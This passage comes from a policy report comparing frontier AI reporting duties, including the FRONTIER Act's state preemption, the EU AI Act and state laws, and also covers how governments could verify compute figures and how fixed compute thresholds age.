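The limit is probably meant to stop an official from extending the duties to smaller companies without a vote in Congress. Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor, stresses in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that the bill focuses on a handful of companies. Concern for smaller companies is fair, but the revenue and spending tests already protect them from the heaviest duties. For the basic duties, the public harm from a missed warning could far outweigh the burden on a company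 of filing an unnecessary report.

An increase could also be hard to reverse. If one Under Secretary raised the threshold to 10^27 and it proved too high, a successor might try to repeal the rule. A company could argue that the law permits only increases, and a court would have to decide.

### Displacing state laws

Section 9 of the bill would prevent states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic risk disclosures, outside audits and incident reports. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the clause targets. A state could argue that duties already in force are not "new", although the ban on enforcing obligations, as well as adopting them, suggests that the sponsors meant to include existing duties. States could continue to protect minors, regulate how people and businesses use AI, and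 apply general laws that do not single out developers.

Section 9 would displace state law for more models than the federal duties would cover. It refers to any AI model, whereas the duties apply only above 10^26 operations. California could not respond to the dangerous model in the example by lowering its own reporting threshold to 3 × 10^25 operations. The company would have no duty in these three areas under either federal or state law.

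The bill would also preempt state rules before the federal replacements were ready. If it became law on 1 March 2027, it would displace the state incident rules that day, but the Under Secretary would have until 28 August to set up a way to receive federal reports. Registration, frameworks and audits would start in March 2028 at the earliest. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute calls the bill the strongest federal proposal so far, but in a statement carried by Capitol Releases it asks Congress to keep state laws in force until the federal rules are ready.

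The June discussion draft would have preempted more state laws than the July bill, including a California requirement to publish summaries of training data, but the preemption would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed it. State laws that are preempted but not repealed can generally be enforced again once preemption ends, so Congress would have had a deadline for deciding whether the federal scheme worked. The July bill has no such sunset clause.

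Many state legislators thought even three years was too long. In a letter of 16 June, 203 of them from 42 states warned that technology companies would use the clause to challenge state measures in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, later said that "three years is a lifetime in AI", according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). He attributed the three-year limit to the FRONTIER Act, but that bill's preemption has no end date, so his objection applies to it with more force.

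A safety group also criticized the draft's safety rules for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Los Angeles Times commentary *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) calls the July bill the strongest federal proposal yet but expresses doubt that Congress will pass it intact.

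Industry groups want one national standard. At the panel Keith covered, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, said that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most. His association estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the association's own assumptions about AI adoption and productivity.

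The argument about small businesses is weak for this bill because few small businesses train models with more than 10^26 operations. Schruers also cited conflicting state rules on age verification, but the FRONTIER Act would leave rules that protect minors to the states.

Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center argued on the same panel that Congress should match the strongest state protections instead of removing them. A strong federal law could then become the common standard, and courts would resolve any direct conflicts.

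### Prospects in December 2026

Saxena reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and said the House could combine the various AI bills in time for a floor vote in December. The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised bill with "floor preemption", which would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in force. She has not released the full text.

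A floor would probably allow a state to cover the dangerous model in the example, because a lower compute threshold protects the public more. A state law that required faster incident reports but no audits would be harder to compare, and Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether such a law is "more protective".

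*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may proceed without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Her revision would also expand incident reporting and add disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. H.R. 9925 lapses on 3 January 2027 if Congress has not passed it, and any version after that will need to be introduced as a new bill.

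Other drafts exist, including one by Anthropic and one by Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz.

The annual defence bill is another possible route, because Congress often attaches unrelated measures to it. According to Lau and colleagues, the AI campaign around this year's bill is about limits on chip sales to China and on remote access to chips. Leaders of both parties in the House support adding chip restrictions, but these would not create a reporting duty for American AI developers.

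In the new Congress, Democrats will have 56 Senate seats and at least 259 in the House. They will need at least four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes usually needed to end debate on a bill, and many more Republicans in both chambers to override a veto. Trump has sought a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in February the White House opposed a Utah bill that also used the 10^26 threshold and required safety plans and incident reports. Floor preemption may make the bill easier for Democrats to support, but it removes much of what Republicans and the industry wanted from a federal law.

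## What the reports have in common and who checks them

Under the FRONTIER Act, the federal government would hear about companies and incidents but seldom about a training run, as the three states do now. The EU and earlier US proposals put more weight on the run itself. Side by side, the duties look like this:

| Scheme | Who reports | Trigger | Timing against the run | Compute used | Clusters | Security of weights | Test results | Incidents | Recipient, with known confidentiality rules |
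|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14110 and the 2024 proposed rule (revoked, never final) | Developers and cluster owners | 10^26 operations, or a cluster above 10^20 operations per second | Quarterly, up to six months ahead | Not listed, but Commerce could ask | Location and capacity | Yes | Yes | Not listed | Commerce; statute bars disclosure |
| 2024 cloud proposal (never final) | US cloud providers | Foreign customer's run, provisionally above 10^26 | Within 15 days of the transaction | Estimate | Type of chip | Yes | No | Past security breaches | Commerce |
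| Order 14409 | Developers that volunteer | Classified capability test | Before release | No | No | No | Government runs its own | No | Federal agencies; nondisclosure and security terms |
| EU AI Act | Providers | 10^25 FLOP | Within two weeks of knowing, usually before or near the start | Yes, with the method | No | On request | On request, or to contest the classification | Yes | Commission; trade secrets stay out of the public list |
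| South Korea | Developers | 10^26 FLOP, advanced technology and serious risk | No published due date | No | No | Not listed | Results of risk work | Within 24 hours (draft) | Science minister |
| California | Frontier developers, with more from large ones | 10^26 operations | No notice of a run | No | No | In the published framework | Published summaries | Within 15 days | Office of Emergency Services; redactions allowed in published documents |
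| New York and Illinois | The same | 10^26 operations | Registration of the company, not the run | No | No | In the published framework | Published summaries | Within 72 hours | State offices; redactions allowed in published documents |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | The same | 10^26 operations | Registration of the company, not the run | No | No | Unauthorised access counts as an incident | Full reports and verifiers' findings | Within 72 hours | Commerce; redactions allowed in published documents |

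### What each government asks about

The state laws mainly require safety plans and incident reports. The revoked US order covered more than training and hardware, and the EU requires more than notice that a model will pass the threshold.

Order 14110 was the broadest scheme and the only one that made owners of US clusters report the clusters' location and capacity. Under the proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), Commerce would also have asked developers about training, weights, red-team results and anything else that bears on safety or national security. Neither the order nor the rule listed a model's total compute among the required items, so Commerce would have learnt that a run exceeded 10^26 operations but would have had to ask by how much.

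The EU's notice does little more than announce a large model, but incident reports follow, and the Commission can demand documents and test results.

CSIS compared nine frameworks: six state bills, the EU's code of practice, a set of company commitments from 2024 and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine include four measures: a written safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk reduction. Advance notice of a training run is not one of them. CSIS also found that the state bills that became law were the modest ones, close to what companies already did. This probably explains why the frameworks share these measures, since large developers already wrote safety frameworks and a state could require one without asking for anything new.

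Reports usually omit the amount of compute used to train the model, which determines who must report. Among the schemes in force, only the EU's requires developers to report it. A New York official who receives an incident report cannot tell from it how far the model exceeds the threshold, and has no routine way to find a company that wrongly believes it is below the threshold.

### What officials would know halfway through a run

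Suppose a US developer decides on 10 February 2027 to train a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations on 30,000 of its own chips. It starts on 1 April, expects to finish on 26 July and plans to sell access worldwide. On 1 June, just over halfway through:

- The European Commission has had the estimate and the method since 24 February at the latest. It doesn't know where the cluster is or when training began, unless it has asked.
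- Under the 2024 US proposal, the first notice would have been due on 15 April. If Commerce had sent its questions five days later, it would have had answers on training, security and weights by 20 May.
- California, New York and Illinois have no information about the run. New York and Illinois may know the company from its registration.
- South Korea may have received nothing, since the duty to submit safety results has no published due date.
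- The US government knows about the model only if the developer chose to ask whether it is covered, or mentioned it informally.

None of these schemes requires a developer to submit tests of a half-trained model. The EU comes closest to having access to such information. In its guidelines, the European Commission treats a model's life cycle as beginning with the large pre-training run, and expects providers to assess systemic risk continuously from then on. The developer should therefore have a current assessment on 1 June, and the Commission could demand it.

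A notice sent before training is also a forecast, and the developer's plans can change. The guidelines do not require a second notice if a run already notified grows from 3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP, although the developer must keep its technical documentation up to date.

### Who checks the figure

Nearly all these duties rely on the developer's own account. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) examined the EU's AI Act, Order 14110 and the UK's voluntary testing, and found that none of the three jurisdictions had an independent technical way to confirm that a reported compute figure was accurate or that developers had disclosed every relevant run. The comparison didn't cover South Korea or the US states, but their published rules don't describe such a method either.

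According to Pistillo and colleagues, one advantage of compute is that an authority can verify the figure after training. This is compatible with Ansari's finding, which is about what governments have set up rather than what they could do. The advantage remains theoretical until a government sets up a check.

Cloud records are the easiest place to start. Providers already log chip-hours, chip types, network traffic and power draw, and Ansari rates these records as usable today. They are too rough to settle a close case, but they can expose a large understatement. Suppose a developer reports 9 × 10^24 operations, and its provider billed it for 70 million chip-hours on chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second. If all those hours went into the run, the chips worked at under 4% of their peak speed. The normal range is 20% to 60%, so an official would have good reason to ask what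 else the chips were doing.

Software can also help to recognise training from signs such as power use and network traffic, and Ansari cites classifiers that did so with 95% accuracy. But if one job in twenty is AI training and the software misclassifies 5% of training jobs and 5% of other jobs, half of the jobs it flags as training will be something else. Nobody has systematically tested such software against customers who disguise their work. Cloud records also miss a developer's own clusters and work split between providers. The 2024 cloud proposal would have used these records, but no scheme in force does.

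Chip counts and energy use can reveal a large cluster that nobody has declared. An Nvidia H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 25,000 of them can use about 420,000 kilowatt-hours a day before cooling. Training BLOOM, an earlier open language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. Infrared images can show the heat of an undeclared data centre, and a register of advanced chips could show who owns enough of them for a large run. But neither power readings nor a chip register can show whether a cluster is training a model or running a climate simulation. According to Ansari, no published study has measured how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm. Order 14110 would have collected the location and capacity of clusters, but none of the schemes uses energy data to check a compute figure.

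**Inspections and audits** can check a reported figure against contracts, logs and machines. Ansari considers physical inspection feasible now, though it takes many staff and shows only what is happening on the day of the visit. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, as quoted in the Federal Register notice, already lets the government inspect a company's books, records and premises and take sworn testimony. That power lasts only as long as Congress keeps renewing the Act, and the 2024 proposal provided only for written questions. Illinois requires an independent audit of a company's compliance with its safety framework, but not of its compute. The European Commission can evaluate a model and demand records, but it would depend on the developer to produce them.

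**Whistleblowers** can reveal what meters cannot, such as a second set of figures or a run the company left out of its report. Concealment is risky in a company with hundreds of engineers because one employee who knows about the run and is willing to speak can expose it. But an authority can't rely on such disclosures. Most of the frameworks CSIS compared protect whistleblowers, though New York's act does not.

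**Measurement in the hardware** would come closest to providing an independent figure. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, but they are meant for debugging and are accessible through the chip's firmware (its built-in software), so a determined owner might falsify them. Researchers have proposed sealed, tamper-resistant meters to count operations. Developers could also save snapshots of the model during training, so that an inspector can rerun selected stretches and check whether they lead from one snapshot to the next. Belfield describes a simpler test, in which an auditor sends cryptographic problems to randomly chosen chips. A chip that is busy training will respond late, and the auditor learns only that it is busy.

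No law uses any of these hardware methods. Ansari cites an estimate that chip makers would need 18 months to four years to develop hardware controls, and that enough chips would have them four years after that. If work began in January 2027, metering would become widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035.

A domestic reporting duty probably doesn't need to wait for sealed meters. It covers a small number of companies, which would find it hard to keep a false report consistent with what their employees and accountants know and what their cloud contracts show. Cloud records, a right of inspection and protection for whistleblowers would expose most large lies. Sealed meters matter more for a treaty between rival states, where one government may help its companies hide a run. Even for a treaty, Ansari argues for hardware that shows signs of tampering, like the equipment nuclear inspectors use,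 rather than tamper-proof hardware.

### What reporting costs

The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that its 2024 proposal would take 5,000 hours a year across all the companies it covered. At $300 an hour for engineers and lawyers, that is $1.5 million, a small fraction of the cost of one frontier training run. The agency made the estimate before finalizing its questions, so the real burden could have been several times greater, but would still have been modest for these companies.

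The EU's basic notice takes even less work, because a developer already has to estimate its compute when it reserves chips. Belfield similarly argues that reporting on risk adds little work, because companies already assess risks before an expensive run.

Incident reports are more burdensome. The same event could require several reports, with deadlines from 24 hours to 15 days, and the laws define "incident" differently. A company has to keep staff available who can investigate and decide quickly. Advance notice of a training run therefore appears to be one of the least burdensome duties, although few schemes include it.

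### Trade secrets and the risk of one large file

A rival could learn little about a model's design from the compute figure alone. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 25 trillion tokens takes about 3 × 10^25 operations, and so does training one with 500 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. The explanation of the estimate reveals more. It shows the number of parameters and the amount of data if the developer used the design method, or the number of chips and the length of the run if it used the hardware method. Early notice also reveals that a new model is coming, which may be very valuable information for competitors and investors.

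The US proposal would have collected more dangerous details. One office would have held the locations of the largest clusters, descriptions of how each company protected its weights, and results from tests of whether models could help make biological weapons. A spy who copied these files would know where to look and which defences to expect. The bureau acknowledged in the Federal Register that the information was "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it.

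Its main answer was the Defense Production Act's general ban on disclosure, which protects trade secrets from competitors and the press but not from hackers. Order 14409 also covers security. The text on the White House website makes access to a model subject to conditions on cybersecurity and insider risk, as well as nondisclosure and intellectual property. The government has not published the framework, so outsiders can't judge how strict those conditions are.

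A safer design would have the authority collect only the compute figure and the dates in advance. Descriptions of security and dangerous test results would stay with the developer, and officials would read them on site. Illinois already lets a developer require auditors to read unredacted documents this way. Officials would have to travel and might lose time in an emergency, but a single break-in could not expose every company's descriptions and results.

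Confidentiality also makes it harder to notice a missing report. If the European Commission published even the names on its required list of models with systemic risk, researchers could compare the list with their own estimates of training compute and ask about any large model missing from it.

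## How long a fixed compute threshold stays useful

Even an accurate compute figure helps only if the threshold still separates the models lawmakers had in mind from the rest. As developers use more compute, a fixed threshold covers more models that are no longer near the frontier. Better training methods can also make models below the threshold as capable as those it was meant to cover. Raising the threshold corrects the first problem but makes the second worse.

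### How fast the largest runs overtake a threshold

Epoch AI estimates that the compute of leading training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of fourfold to sixfold. Suppose a legislature sets a threshold at twice the largest existing run. At fivefold growth, the time until the largest run reaches it is:

ln 2 / ln 5 ≈ 0.43 years, or about five months

The threshold is a tenth of the largest run once that run has grown twentyfold:

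ln 20 / ln 5 ≈ 1.86 years, or about 22 months

At fourfold growth the two periods are 6 and 26 months, and at sixfold growth just under 5 and 20 months. A bill that takes a year to pass could therefore be out of date before it takes effect.

The US threshold of 10^26 operations, set in Executive Order 14110, was about twice the compute of the largest model of 2023, Google's Gemini Ultra, which Epoch AI puts at roughly 5 × 10^25. At fivefold annual growth, a larger model should have passed the threshold by about mid-2024. The first known model to do so, xAI's Grok 3, came out in February 2025 at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26, more than four times the threshold. The size of the largest training run rises in jumps because companies build clusters in large steps. GPT-4, at an estimated 2.1 × 10^25, had already passed the EU's threshold before the AI Act became law.

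Since then, the size of the largest known run has barely increased. In July 2026 the largest run in Epoch AI's data was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26. If the trend had continued from Gemini Ultra, the largest run would have reached about 3 × 10^27 by then, six times as much. Either growth has slowed or companies have stopped disclosing enough for outsiders to see it. Outsiders can't tell which from public data, because developers of closed models released in 2026 have mostly not published compute figures.

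Growth in training compute may well slow. Longer training times have provided about a third of the increase since 2018, and Epoch AI suggests that if runs stop getting longer, overall growth could slow after 2027 unless developers add chips faster. If the compute used in the largest runs only doubled each year, they would take a year to reach a threshold set at twice the largest run, and more than four years from when it was set to reach ten times the threshold.

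### How many models exceed the thresholds

By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models above 10^25 operations. It thought another 22 were below that level but could not rule them out. It rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision. For several others it inferred compute from benchmark scores, a method with an average error of a factor of 2.2. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is 6.4 × 10^25, so an error of that size could put the true figure at 1.4 × 10^26, above the US threshold.

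The models on the list above 10^26 are Grok 3 and, less certainly, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Opus 4 is 1.5 × 10^26, with a range that starts at half the threshold. Grok 4 came later. There may be many others by now, but nobody outside the companies can count them reliably.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast the numbers to 2028 in three steps:

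1. They projected the total compute used for AI, which grows about 4.1-fold a year in their median case. This blends a historical rate of 6.3 with another analyst's estimate of 3.4, and they admit that the weighting is subjective.
2. They assigned 40% of that compute in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028, to training models that developers release.
3. They divided the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest took about 90% of it.

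They ran this calculation 1,000 times with varying assumptions, such as the share of a year's training compute that goes into the largest run. The table gives their median for the total number of models released by the end of each year, with the 90% interval in brackets.

| End of year | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 (0–0) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
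| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

When Kumar and Manning applied the method to 2020–2023, every actual count fell within their 90% intervals. They had fitted the model to data that included those years, so this is weaker support than a test on later years would be. Their medians are probably too low, because the database covers only "notable" models, such as those with many users or high training costs. But some of these models will never be on sale in the EU or the United States, so the totals do not predict how many reports any one authority will receive.

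Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, close to Kumar and Manning's 24. It projects 80 by the start of 2028, compared with their 47, and 235 by 2030. Both projections use the same database, so their similar counts for the start of 2027 are not independent confirmation. Epoch AI's scenarios for 2030 range from 61 to 528 models, and the result depends more on how many models developers release each year than on how much they invest in the largest run. Epoch AI also counts a base model and its later variants as one model, while a law might count them separately.

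An older threshold, 10^23 operations, now covers many more models than it did in 2020. Only two models had exceeded it that year, and developers released over 40 more in 2023 alone, according to Epoch AI. By May 2025 there were at least 324. The Treasury still uses 10^23 operations as its trigger for investment notices, although it has proposed dropping that threshold.

A fixed threshold stays workable for longer when it triggers only a notice than when each model needs close examination. Kumar and Manning's medians imply about 48 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2028, or roughly one a week. The AI Office could easily read one short notice a week, but the 36 people in its evaluation unit could not evaluate a new model every week.

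### The falling cost of a large run

A fixed threshold also gradually comes to cover smaller companies. Epoch AI projects that the computing speed a dollar buys will grow about 1.3-fold a year, and cites earlier work that estimated 1.4-fold. If a run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million in 2026, it would cost $51 million to $59 million in 2028 and $19 million to $27 million in 2031. These figures assume that the price of using chips falls in line with hardware costs, which a shortage could prevent. SB 1047's cost test would have excluded the cheaper runs, but the three state laws have no such test.

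### Capable models below the threshold

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance. Estimates of this gain range from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. A capability that needs 10^26 operations today would, after three years, need about 1.7 × 10^25 at the low estimate and 6.7 × 10^23 at the high one. The first figure is still above the EU's threshold, while the second is less than a tenth of it. Because the estimates differ so much, a legislature could not sensibly write a schedule of future threshold reductions into law.

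New capabilities could still appear first in the largest runs, which would give an authority some warning before smaller runs produced them. Recent evidence for this is mixed. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, and that GPT-4.5 was widely considered disappointing.

Developers can also build on existing models, either by training a small model on the outputs of a large one (distillation) or by reusing or enlarging an earlier model. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that reuse can cut the compute for a new model by up to about a factor of ten. They warn that the experiments behind their estimates were not designed to measure such savings.

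Small models can be very strong in particular fields. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that OpenAI's o3-mini matched o1 in mathematics and coding only a few months after o1 came out. Epoch AI thinks that o1 took more than 10^25 operations to train and that o3-mini probably took fewer. If so, only o1 was above the EU's threshold, although the two models had similar coding ability, which matters for cyberattacks.

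Training compute also excludes inference, the computation a model performs when someone uses it. Many recent models work through a problem at length before answering, and they do better with more computation. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a large enough increase in computation per answer can make up for roughly a hundredfold reduction in training compute. But the developer pays for training once and for inference with every answer, so this substitution is expensive for a popular chatbot and more affordable for a few valuable tasks, such as searching for a serious software flaw.

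Ansari (2026) found in *Beyond Training* that the EU's compute threshold, the one in Order 14110 and the UK's voluntary approach all failed to account for inference. The definitions in California, New York, Illinois and South Korea also count only training. Ansari calls the idea that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier", which is fair if "determines" means that nothing else matters. Training compute still correlates with capability, and he considers thresholds useful for a first screening.

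### A threshold tied to the largest model

One response to growth in training compute is to use a threshold that rises automatically. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* uses both a fixed threshold and a moving one. It calls a model "large-scale" if its training took more than 10^23 operations, and "frontier" if it was among the ten largest at its release.

Kumar and Manning describe a relative threshold that regulators could use. Every three months, the authority would identify the existing model trained with the most compute, and its rules would apply to any new model trained with at least a tenth as much. They forecast that this would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models each year from 2025 to 2028, although the 90% intervals run from about 6 to 35. Under the fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the number of new models covered each year would rise from about 22 in 2025 to 48 in 2028.

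The moving threshold keeps an authority's workload steady, but a model does not become safer because someone else has trained a larger one. Suppose the largest run used 5 × 10^26 operations, which sets the threshold at 5 × 10^25, and one company then trains a model with 5 × 10^27. In the next period the threshold rises to 5 × 10^26, and developers no longer have to report a new model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. If a model trained with that much compute could help someone make a biological weapon before the change, it still can. Kumar and Manning accept that the choice between a fixed and a moving threshold depends on whether risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from a model's position relative to the frontier.

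A company that plans a run six months ahead would also not know which threshold will apply when it starts. The authority would need to know how much compute the largest run used, which developers now tend to keep secret. It could require them to disclose the figure, but that requirement would need a fixed trigger.

### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds usually argue that they only select models for a closer look. Bommasani and colleagues support this use but say compute should not be used alone. They recommend judging any threshold by when the quantity it uses becomes known, how far experts agree on how to measure it, and whether outsiders can check it. Compute does well on timing and reasonably well on the other two.

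This defence works for harmless models above the threshold, because the closer look can clear them, but not for dangerous models below it, which never get a closer look. An authority could lower the threshold and accept more notices, which is manageable if the notice is short. But a threshold low enough to catch every efficient model would also catch university projects and small companies, and the number of notices could make the important ones hard to find.

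### Counting every stage of training

Laws can close some gaps by counting more of the compute that goes into a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite industry observers who estimate that training after the initial run accounts for 10% to 20% of total compute. California and the EU already count this later training. Pistillo and Villalobos would also adjust the total for the compute a developer saves by reusing an earlier model.

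A longer list of things to count creates more disputes about what belongs on it. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask, for example, what should happen if models keep learning after release. A model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations that then used 10^23 a day for further learning would pass 10^26 after 200 days in public use, too late for a notice to give any advance warning. They also ask whether a model should count as large if a larger model discovered the design that made it efficient. States could answer these questions differently, so the same model might be above the threshold in one state and below it in another.

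Adjusting for savings is also difficult because "up to ten times" is an upper limit. A law that applied a tenfold adjustment to everyone would treat developers who saved very little as if they had trained much larger models. Better algorithms also reduce the compute that training actually uses, and more careful counting can't change that.

### Adding capability tests

Testing whether a model can find software flaws or help with weapons measures the danger more directly than compute does. The EU lets the Commission use benchmark results to designate smaller models, and the classified test under Order 14409 replaces compute altogether.

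Tests come too late to provide advance notice. A more basic problem, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, is that developers have a reason not to look for bad results if those results trigger legal duties. The public depends heavily on developers to investigate their own models, so discouraging tests could leave everyone knowing less. Experts also disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them, especially for tendencies such as deception.

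An authority could reduce the incentive problem by requiring the tests, or running them itself, for every model above a fairly low compute threshold. Developers could not then avoid the duties by not testing. Compute would still trigger testing, and the authority would use the results to decide whether to impose more burdensome requirements. This approach would still miss models below that threshold, and the authority would need enough qualified testers.

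### Regulating large developers instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, would base coverage mainly on the developer rather than the model. In their sample text, a law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced, general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. A company that spent $800 million in 2026 and plans to spend $1.2 billion in 2027 would be covered in 2027, whatever the size of its models.

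One argument for regulating companies rather than individual models is that frontier companies change more slowly than their methods, and that some risks do not come from any particular model. For example, a developer could let a spy steal a valuable training method, fail to notice a saboteur on its staff, or quietly abolish an internal safety committee. Banking law already places many duties on firms according to their size, partly because financial products change so quickly.

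Reporting rules that cover companies instead of models also remove the need to define when a modified model becomes a new one. A covered company could report at regular intervals on everything it is training, including small models such as o3-mini. A government could require it to list planned runs in the same report, though Ball and Ramakrishnan do not propose this specifically.

The obvious way to avoid the rule is to divide the spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that courts and regulators already treat companies under common control as one, and that so few firms work at the frontier that such a scheme would be easy to spot. Outsiders have some means of checking the largest firms, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing capacity that five leading developers use. A private company abroad that publishes no accounts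 would be harder to check.

A fixed spending threshold also becomes outdated. Epoch AI found that investment in the hardware for the largest training runs has grown about threefold a year. A developer that spends $100 million and increases its budget at that rate would pass $1 billion in just over two years. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending threshold to need revision less often than a compute threshold, which seems plausible, but they do not expect it to last indefinitely.

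Small developers are the more serious gap. Bommasani and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that a small organisation can build a very influential model, and they advise against general measures of company size. A test based on AI spending is better than one based on headcount, which would catch large firms that are only experimenting with AI, but a spending test would still miss a small company with a dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede this and say they have no very good answer for risky systems behind the frontier.

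They also consider combined triggers. A law that covered any developer that either trains a model with more than 10^26 operations or spends more than $1 billion a year would reach small models from large companies and very large models from small ones. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act already use both compute and financial tests, but their heavier duties apply only to developers that meet both. Applying those duties to developers that meet either test would close more gaps than adjusting either number. A small company that trained a dangerous model below the compute threshold would still not have to report it, and an authority would probably learn of the model only after its release.

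## Durable law against rules that can be changed or revoked

No method of setting a threshold keeps it accurate for long, so a reporting law needs a way to correct it. The easiest rules to correct are usually also the easiest to abolish. Lawmakers therefore must decide how hard it should be to end the reporting duty (its durability) and how quickly officials should be able to change its content, above all the threshold (its adaptability). Order 14110 was adaptable but easy to revoke, while California's SB 53 is more durable but slower to adjust. A law can also combine a durable duty with a threshold that officials can change quickly.

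### Why make the duty hard to end

Companies prepare more carefully for a reporting duty they expect to last. To report training compute reliably, a developer has to decide which runs count, log the chips each run uses and make someone responsible for the figure. If one government drops the duty and the next restores it, the company pays for much of this work twice. This argument is stronger for yearly audits than for short notices, which cost little to prepare.

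A better reason for durability is that records become more useful as they accumulate. After five years of notices, an authority can compare planned with actual compute, see which developers routinely underestimate, and ask questions when a company that usually files in spring files nothing. A gap of several years is hard to fill later because staff leave and companies delete logs. The Bureau of Industry and Security had completed only one survey when Order 14110 ended, so it could not compare answers over time.

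A statutory duty, good or bad, also survives a change of government unless the new legislature repeals it. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper that the Institute for Law & AI published after the 2024 veto of SB 1047, describes this resilience as a benefit lawmakers get in return for the difficulty of passing a statute. Statutes also have more democratic legitimacy and are protected from some of the legal challenges that can defeat an agency's rule.

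### Why make it easy to correct

The best-known argument for correctable rules comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he described a "dilemma of control". Early on, a society can still steer a technology but doesn't know enough about the harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

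*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it was easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. By the time people could measure it, too much else depended on cars to change them easily. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo it at little expense.

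By that standard, a threshold that an agency can change within months is better than one that only a new statute can change. But Collingridge was writing about technologies, and his dilemma is also a reason to act early, because a government that waits for full evidence may find the industry too established to regulate.

Officials who can change only the number in a technical definition cannot fix the definition when the measure itself stops working. In the 1990s, for example, US export controls defined a supercomputer by how many million theoretical operations per second it could perform. Ordinary commercial machines soon passed the limit, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure stopped being useful, and according to *Legal Considerations* the controls were then "ineffective at best" for several years.

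The same may be happening to training compute. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that frontier AI laws largely assume that larger pre-training runs produce more capable models, at a time when companies are turning to other methods.

Croy objects that flexibility costs money, and that early in a technology's life nobody can estimate how bad the mistakes will be, so nobody can say how much flexibility is worth paying for. He would include some correctable options among those a society pursues, without insisting that all of them be correctable. His objection is weaker for a compute threshold, because the burdens of keeping it changeable are mostly known in advance: officials' time, the delay for public comment and some uncertainty for companies planning their next run.

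Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, makes a similar argument about statutes. When a law expires, the legislature must decide again, with more information, which is most valuable when the first decision was likely to be wrong. He adds that the public often overestimates a newly recognised risk, so a legislature under pressure to act can pass a temporary law and reconsider it when people are calmer.

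Waiting is useful only if evidence arrives in the meantime, and for large training runs, much of that evidence would come from the reports. A government that drops the reporting duty until it knows more therefore loses one of its main ways of learning. This is a good reason to make the duty hard to end but the compute threshold easy to change.

### How slowly agencies revise their rules

Letting an agency set the compute threshold helps only if the agency acts. Many US scholars believe that agency rulemaking has "ossified" since the 1970s as courts, presidents and Congress kept adding requirements, but the evidence for this is disputed.

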